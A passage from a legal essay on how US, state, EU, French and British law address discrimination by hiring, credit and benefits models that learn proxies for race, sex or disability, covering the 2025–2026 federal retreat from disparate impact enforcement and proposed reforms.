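Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, such as schools, hospitals and police forces. Federal regulations under Title VI also banned practices with a discriminatory effect, and Martha Sandoval relied on them to challenge Alabama's policy of offering its driving test only in English. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that private individuals could not sue to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to the agencies that provided the money.

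In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to stop using disparate impact liability as far as they could and to reconsider pending cases and settlements that relied on it. That December, the Justice Department repealed the disparate impact provision of its Title VI regulations (Banks, Charles and colleagues, *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, 2026). If a police force that receives Justice Department money uses a model that has learned a proxy for race, the people affected cannot sue over the model's effects under Title VI, and the department no longer has a disparate impact rule to enforce on their behalf.

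In September 2025 the EEOC told its field offices to close every charge that alleged only disparate impact by the end of the month. It sent the workers letters allowing them to sue. A former Amazon delivery driver, who alleged that delivery quotas denied women toilet breaks, has sued the agency for closing her charge. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency also took down its guidance on AI in hiring and cut the jobs of many statisticians and labour economists. A later administration could reopen investigations quickly, but it would need much longer to replace those specialists.

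The EEOC is also giving up workforce data. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers in ten broad job categories. Greene's *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (2026) reported that the agency voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the requirement. The agency voted to drop it in December, according to the Associated Press's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026). The reports covered employees, not applicants, so investigators could not use them to calculate a screening model's pass rates. But investigators could use them to identify employers with unusually few workers from a certain group.

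It is also riskier for an employer to repair its own model since the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines in June 2026. The guidelines encouraged employers to act when they found that a practice had an adverse impact, and an employer could defend itself by showing that it had relied on the guidelines in good faith. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers have lost this defence. They would need it most if someone from group W sued over a change meant to help group B.

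Two agencies that enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act have also changed their policies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its lending rules, effective 21 July 2026. On 7 August, the Federal Trade Commission announced in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* that it would "no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context". It also abandoned the theory that discrimination can be an unfair business practice under its general consumer protection powers.

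That theory mattered for hiring software. In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) complained to the FTC about personality tests sold by the consulting company Aon, alleging that they screened for traits that are close proxies for autism and mental health disabilities. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, the ACLU called the tests unfair and Aon's "bias free" marketing deceptive. The FTC could still pursue the marketing claim, but vendors can avoid such claims by promising less about their products.

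Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* lists the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) among the agencies that have rejected or stepped back from disparate impact. In January 2026 HUD proposed deleting its disparate impact regulations and leaving the subject to the courts.

### What private claimants can still do

None of these decisions repeals a statute. Djuric (2026), in *DOJ concludes disparate-impact liability guidelines under Title VII are unconstitutional*, points out that the Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion on employment does not protect employers from private or state claims. The FTC attached a similar warning to its own statement, noting that it does not override federal, state or local law. The position differs from one statute to another:

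| Area and statute | Federal agencies | Private claims about a model's effects |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs: race, sex, religion (Title VII) | The EEOC has closed charges based only on impact | Available under the 1991 text |
| Jobs: age | The EEOC has closed these charges too | Available to employees; courts disagree about applicants |
| Jobs: disability | The EEOC has closed these charges too | Available; the statute covers criteria that "tend to screen out" disabled people |
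| Housing | HUD has proposed deleting its rules | Available; the Supreme Court confirmed this in 2015 |
| Credit | The FTC and the consumer bureau recognise only intentional discrimination | Uncertain; the Supreme Court has never decided |
| Federally funded programmes (Title VI) | The Justice Department has repealed its rule | Unavailable since *Sandoval* |

Private claims about lending are the most vulnerable. *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, compares the wording of several statutes. Title VII and the age discrimination statute cover actions that "otherwise adversely affect" someone's status as an employee. The credit statute has no similar phrase and only forbids lenders to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" a protected characteristic.

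The textual argument is serious, but it has not persuaded many judges. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* quotes Lina Khan, the FTC's previous chair, as saying in 2024 that every court to face the question had accepted disparate impact claims under the statute. According to the opinion, those courts relied on legislative history or did not examine the question. In 2018 the same office informally advised that the broader reading was reasonable, at a time when courts deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. Courts no longer do, so they are also free to reject the consumer bureau's new rule. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) considers it unclear whether they will accept it.

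If the courts adopt the opinion's reading, the federal credit statute will mostly not cover learned proxies in lending. Under that reading, a lender still discriminates intentionally if it picks a neutral trait because it expects the trait to track race, but nobody picks a learned proxy for that reason. A lender that discovered a learned proxy and kept it because it predicted defaults would probably avoid liability too, since it would be acting in spite of the effect on a group, not because of it.

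Part of the opinion's reasoning does not fit models. According to the opinion, a decision made without considering a protected characteristic would be the same if that characteristic were different. This is true if an auditor changes only the label for that characteristic. But if an applicant had belonged to another group, her address, schooling and job history might also have been different, and a model that combined these into a proxy could have given her a different score.

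The employment opinion would also make it much harder for claimants to rely on less discriminatory alternatives. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's approach, a claimant would have to prove that her alternative is equally effective, taking its cost into account, and the employer would win if the alternative's effectiveness is reasonably debatable. It is debatable for the expert's version of the invented model, which might pass 17 fewer good candidates or no fewer. The opinion does not address age claims, such as those of the more than 15,000 people in the age group in *Mobley v. Workday*. Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in court (*DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

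### The constitutional argument

Those arguments go back to *Ricci*, the firefighters' case. The majority decided only what Title VII required. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that disparate impact law places "a racial thumb on the scales", and predicted that the Supreme Court would eventually have to decide whether that law is constitutional.

He reasoned that an employer that fears liability for a racial gap will examine its results by race and make decisions based on them, which is itself racial discrimination. If the government may not discriminate by race, he argued, it may not make private employers do so either.

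Two later decisions strengthened the argument. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ended race-conscious university admissions and refused to treat uses of race more leniently when they were meant to help disadvantaged groups. *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) concerned a second majority-Black congressional district, which Louisiana had drawn after courts found that its previous map probably diluted Black votes. Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act in 1982 so that voters could challenge discriminatory results without proving intent, but the Court limited liability to circumstances that give rise to a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, objecting that the majority was turning an effects test into a purpose test.

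The Office of Legal Counsel wants to do the same to Title VII. *Griggs* is an obstacle because Duke Power's workers won even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The office responds in its opinion that those findings were doubtful, because the company had segregated jobs and facilities and had introduced its new tests on the day Title VII took effect. The office may well be right about Duke Power, but the Supreme Court did not rely on that argument, and the test that Congress wrote into the statute in 1991 does not mention intent.

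Banks and colleagues think the current Court may well extend *Callais*, but argue that it should not. They distinguish three situations: a model produces unequal results, a model relies on proxies for race, and a person looks at the results and tries to reduce the gap. In their view, only the person in the third situation takes race into account. They would keep disparate impact law because it is the main way to address disparities that arise without intent or an explicit racial classification.

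This distinction protects measuring a model's effects better than it protects repairing the model. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that an employer that retrains its model on reweighted data to narrow a racial gap could face a discrimination claim. Scholars they cite disagree about this risk. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang expect courts to treat most algorithmic fairness methods as affirmative action, while Pauline Kim argues that adjusting a model with racial effects in mind does not classify anyone by race.

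The invented employer cannot show that its flagged component measures anything relevant to the job, which is a better reason for removing it than racial balance. Kim and Eisler's argument that experts can rerun models also helps to answer the fear of quotas, because an expert who reruns the model with the component fixed can show how much of the gap comes from it. The employer then has something specific to repair.

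The Office of Legal Counsel's reading would also weaken claims by white and male applicants, although the Office insists in its opinion that disparate impact law protects majority groups equally. The language models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Black and female candidates. A white man rejected by such a model would struggle to prove that the employer intended to discriminate, and a disparate impact claim that depended on signs of intent would help him little more.

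### State law and attempts to override it

State agencies and legislatures can still act. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that its model was more likely to refuse Black and Hispanic borrowers or offer them worse terms. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the state faulted Earnest for not testing its models and for training them on arbitrary human decisions. Earnest agreed to test its models in future. The state relied on its own law as well as the federal credit statute, so the new federal reading of that statute would not have defeated the whole case.

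New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025. They cover employment, housing, lending and other areas, and apply to automated tools. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one. They require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. They do not require employers to test for bias, but they give them a reason to, because a court may consider whether an employer tested, how well it did so and what it did about the results.

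Colorado tried to go further with its 2024 AI Act, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess high-risk systems every year. The legislature postponed the law, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that a duty to prevent disparate impacts violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In May the legislature replaced the act with a narrower law that relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review and is due to take effect in January 2027. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply to models.

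The federal government has looked for a more general way to override state law. Executive Order 14281 directed officials to examine whether federal law pre-empts state disparate impact rules. Another order, in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and singled out Colorado's. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation.

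Title VII also leaves state discrimination laws in force unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. A challenger could argue that a state law requiring an employer to change a model to reduce a racial gap forbids what *Ricci* protects. That argument is stronger against a duty to equalise results than against a duty to test a model or justify its effects. It would not apply to a state rule on age or disability that left race out.

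### European equality bodies and the AI Act

Every EU country must have an equality body, but these bodies have had very different powers. The Dutch and French bodies that found Facebook's job advertisements discriminatory could only issue advice. EU Directives 2024/1499 and 2024/1500 set minimum standards for equality bodies, and member states had to put them into national law by 19 June 2026.

Under the directives, equality bodies must be independent, have enough resources and be able to obtain the information they need to establish whether discrimination occurred. In court, they must be able to submit observations and do at least one of three other things: sue on behalf of victims, support a victim's case, or sue in their own name in the public interest. The last power would be the most useful against a learned proxy, because the equality body would not need a complainant who knows that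 a model rejected her.

The directives let each country choose whether its equality body issues binding decisions or non-binding opinions. Countries must arrange some follow-up to opinions, such as a duty to report back, but a company can comply with that duty by reporting that it disagrees, roughly as Meta did in France.

The AI Act provides stronger enforcement powers. It classes most systems for hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits as high-risk. National authorities will be able to inspect documentation and training data, see source code under certain conditions, and order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. Equality bodies will also be able to obtain documentation and, if it is not enough to establish whether a system breaches fundamental rights law, ask the national authority to organise a technical test. A provider that breaks the rules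 on high-risk systems faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Those rules were due to apply to hiring, credit and benefits systems from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. A system already in use on the starting date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities have until 2030 to make older systems comply. A company could therefore keep using an old model for years, and regulators would have to decide whether each round of retraining counted as a significant change.

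The Act does not replace discrimination law. It requires providers to look for bias in their data, but it sets no maximum gap between groups and gives victims no compensation. A person can complain to the national authority and ask the deployer to explain a high-risk system's role in a decision about her. To get a remedy for herself, she still has to sue under other laws.

### The French benefits score

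Campaigners in France have directly challenged a model that the family benefits agency, CNAF, uses to help choose whose claims to check. The model gives each household a risk score. Older versions of its code, which the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published in 2023, raised the score for people with low incomes, unemployed people, residents of poor neighbourhoods and some disabled people who worked. These inputs are legal to collect and useful for calculating benefits, but together they direct checks towards people who are more likely to be disabled or single mothers.

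In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature and Amnesty International France, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. They relied on discrimination and data protection law. More than a year later, the court had not ruled.

The agency's best argument is that the score finds incorrect payments. Many of these arise because claimants' incomes and households change often, which happens more to people in insecure work. The court would then have to ask whether the agency could find those payments without checking the same groups so heavily, for example by taking income data directly from employers or choosing more households to check at random.

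In this kind of action, unlike an individual claim, nobody has to prove that the score caused a particular check, and if the Conseil d'État annuls the decision to use the system, the annulment applies to everyone. The action is available only against public bodies, so a challenge to a private employer's model would need a different procedure.

### Britain

Britain has no general AI statute, so a claimant relies on the Equality Act 2010 and data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on fully automated decisions but kept people's rights to be told about them, contest them and ask for human intervention. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate an organisation, require it to produce a plan for ending unlawful conduct, seek a court order and fund other people's cases.

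The Equality and Human Rights Commission helped to fund the case of Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who lost access to his Uber Eats account after the app's facial checks repeatedly failed to match his selfies. He received a settlement in 2024, before a final hearing, so no tribunal decided whether the software was discriminatory.

In Britain, public authorities must also have "due regard" to equality when they act, a duty that private employers generally do not have. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this duty to facial recognition. It found no clear evidence that the software was biased by race or sex, but held that the police had broken the law by not doing enough to find out whether it was. The manufacturer's refusal to disclose its training data did not excuse them. If the invented employer were a government department, the applicant would therefore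 not need pass rates to challenge its failure to test the model.

### Why few claims reach judgment

Most people rejected by a model never find out that a model was responsible. A job applicant gets the same short email whether a recruiter or a program turned her down. She also has little time to investigate, since in the United States she must normally file a discrimination charge within 180 or 300 days. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require larger businesses to tell people before using certain automated tools for major decisions, including hiring. But the requirement covers only tools that replace or largely replace human judgment, which gives businesses an incentive to keep a recruiter nominally in charge.

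One way around this problem is to let an organisation sue without an identifiable victim. In *Feryn* (2008), a Belgian equality body sued a company whose director had said publicly that he would not hire immigrants to fit garage doors. The ECJ held that there could be discrimination even without an identifiable victim. Whether an organisation may bring such a case depends on national law. An organisation challenging a model would have no such public statement to rely on, so it would also need evidence like Global Witness's.

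Cost is the next obstacle, and one applicant would rarely sue alone, as the invented case shows. The expert's version would pass 240 more people from group B, and the employer hires 300 of the 3,400 people who pass. If everyone who passes has an equal chance of being hired, about 21 of those 240 would get jobs. The original model rejected 3,000 people from group B, so each lost, on average, a 0.7% chance of a job. If each job would have brought someone an extra $50,000, an individual claim is worth about $350, and all the claims together are worth just over $1 million.

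The expert's work alone would cost far more than $350. Title VII makes the problem worse. The Congressional Research Service notes that a claimant who proves disparate impact can recover lost pay but not the further damages available for intentional discrimination. Seyfarth Shaw doubts that private lawyers will replace the EEOC, since the expense and the difficulty of identifying victims have long kept them away from large hiring cases.

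Group actions would spread the cost, but American claimants must show that they have enough in common to sue together. Many workers have also agreed to take disputes to private arbitration, and in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018) the Supreme Court allowed employers to require workers to arbitrate individually. Someone with a $350 claim then has to pay for their own expert. An arbitrator's award is usually private, so the next applicant may not hear about it.

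The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that a worker's agreement to arbitrate does not bind the EEOC, so the agency could still take the worker's case to court. When the EEOC stopped pursuing disparate impact, workers with these agreements lost that route to court as well as free legal help. Applicants may be better placed than employees if they have not yet signed an arbitration agreement, and a software vendor may have no agreement with them at all.

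British employers cannot normally use an arbitration clause to keep a discrimination claim out of a tribunal, but people must join a group tribunal claim individually. The EU's 2020 directive on representative actions lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people at once. It covers data protection law and the AI Act, but not the main discrimination directives, and a job applicant does not clearly count as a consumer.

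By the time a court rules, the deployer may have replaced the model. Mobley filed his case in 2023, and a hearing on whether it can continue as a group claim is due in March 2027. The AI Act generally requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for only six months, far less time than a lawsuit takes. California's four-year requirement is more realistic. A court can also order the employer to test every new version for a set period, so that the order still applies after the model changes.

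Some remedies leave the model unchanged. A British employment tribunal can award compensation and recommend steps that would reduce the harm to the claimant, but since 2015 it has been unable to recommend changes for the benefit of other workers. Once the claimant has found another job, the tribunal may have nothing left to recommend. An employer willing to pay a few awards can continue to use the model.

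American settlements have sometimes done more. SafeRent's tenant-screening system gave a low score to Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, and she was refused a flat despite having paid her rent without fail for 16 years. The system had not properly accounted for her voucher, although vouchers pay about 73% of the rent on average. SafeRent paid almost $2.3 million and agreed that outside experts acceptable to the claimants would validate its future scores. The FTC went further in 2023, banning the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and making it delete the models it had built from customers' images. The FTC had alleged that false matches were more common in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Under its new policy, the FTC could challenge careless use of such a system, but not its unequal effects alone.

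### Proposed reforms and the objections to them

The most common proposal is to make testing compulsory. New York City has enforced such a law since July 2023. It requires an independent audit of certain hiring tools every year, and employers must publish the pass rates by sex, race and ethnicity. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found published audits from only 18. The law lets an employer decide whether its tool plays a large enough part in decisions to be covered, so outsiders could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

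The city barely enforced the law either. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, but state auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. Covering every screening tool, regardless of how much employers relied on it, would close the largest gap in the law. The law would also need an agency that looked for violations instead of waiting for complaints from applicants who do not know about the tool.

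Employers object that testing produces evidence against them. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.63 risks a lawsuit, whereas the disparity may go unnoticed if nobody tests for it. Legislators could protect employers that test and promptly fix what they find, but a company could then gain protection through a lenient audit. I would prefer a narrower protection that lets a court reduce damages for an employer that tested properly, without excusing the practice. The constitutional objection is weaker against testing than against repair. Djuric notes that even the Justice Department's opinion does not prohibit employers from monitoring their selection tools statistically.

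Better access to data would help outsiders check those tests. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks, including discrimination. Legislators could extend this to companies that sell hiring or credit models. The companies would object that access exposes trade secrets and applicants' personal data, and that it could help people game the model. Limiting access to secure facilities and small groups of approved researchers would address most of these concerns, but would exclude a claimant's own expert. Researchers would still learn little about ethnicity if nobody had recorded it.

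Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius has argued for rules that differ by sector, because a fair use of data in one setting may be unfair in another. An insurer must distinguish between risks, while police should not suspect people for living in a certain district. The EU's new consumer credit rules, which apply from November 2026, follow this approach by barring lenders from using social network data to assess borrowers. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups in AI hiring tools.

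Bans on particular inputs are easy to understand and enforce, but a model can often rebuild a learned proxy from the remaining inputs. Sector rules also leave gaps between sectors, and a vendor may sell the same model to employers, landlords and lenders. Sector rules work better when they specify what a deployer must prove, such as how a credit score relates to repayment, than when they list forbidden data.

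The US Congress could reverse *Sandoval* by letting private individuals sue federally funded programmes over disparate impact. The Congressional Research Service mentions this option and the opposite one, abolishing some disparate impact claims. Defendants would immediately raise the constitutional argument against a new right to sue, and the Supreme Court might use the first case to decide it for every statute.

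Banks and colleagues raise a problem that none of these measures would solve. A model can sort people into groups that resemble a racial group without matching it, or that match no group the law recognises. Legislators could extend protection to such groups, but a group that exists only inside one model may disappear when someone retrains that model, and its members may not know they belong to it. Protecting every group a model produces could also obscure why the law singles out race and sex.
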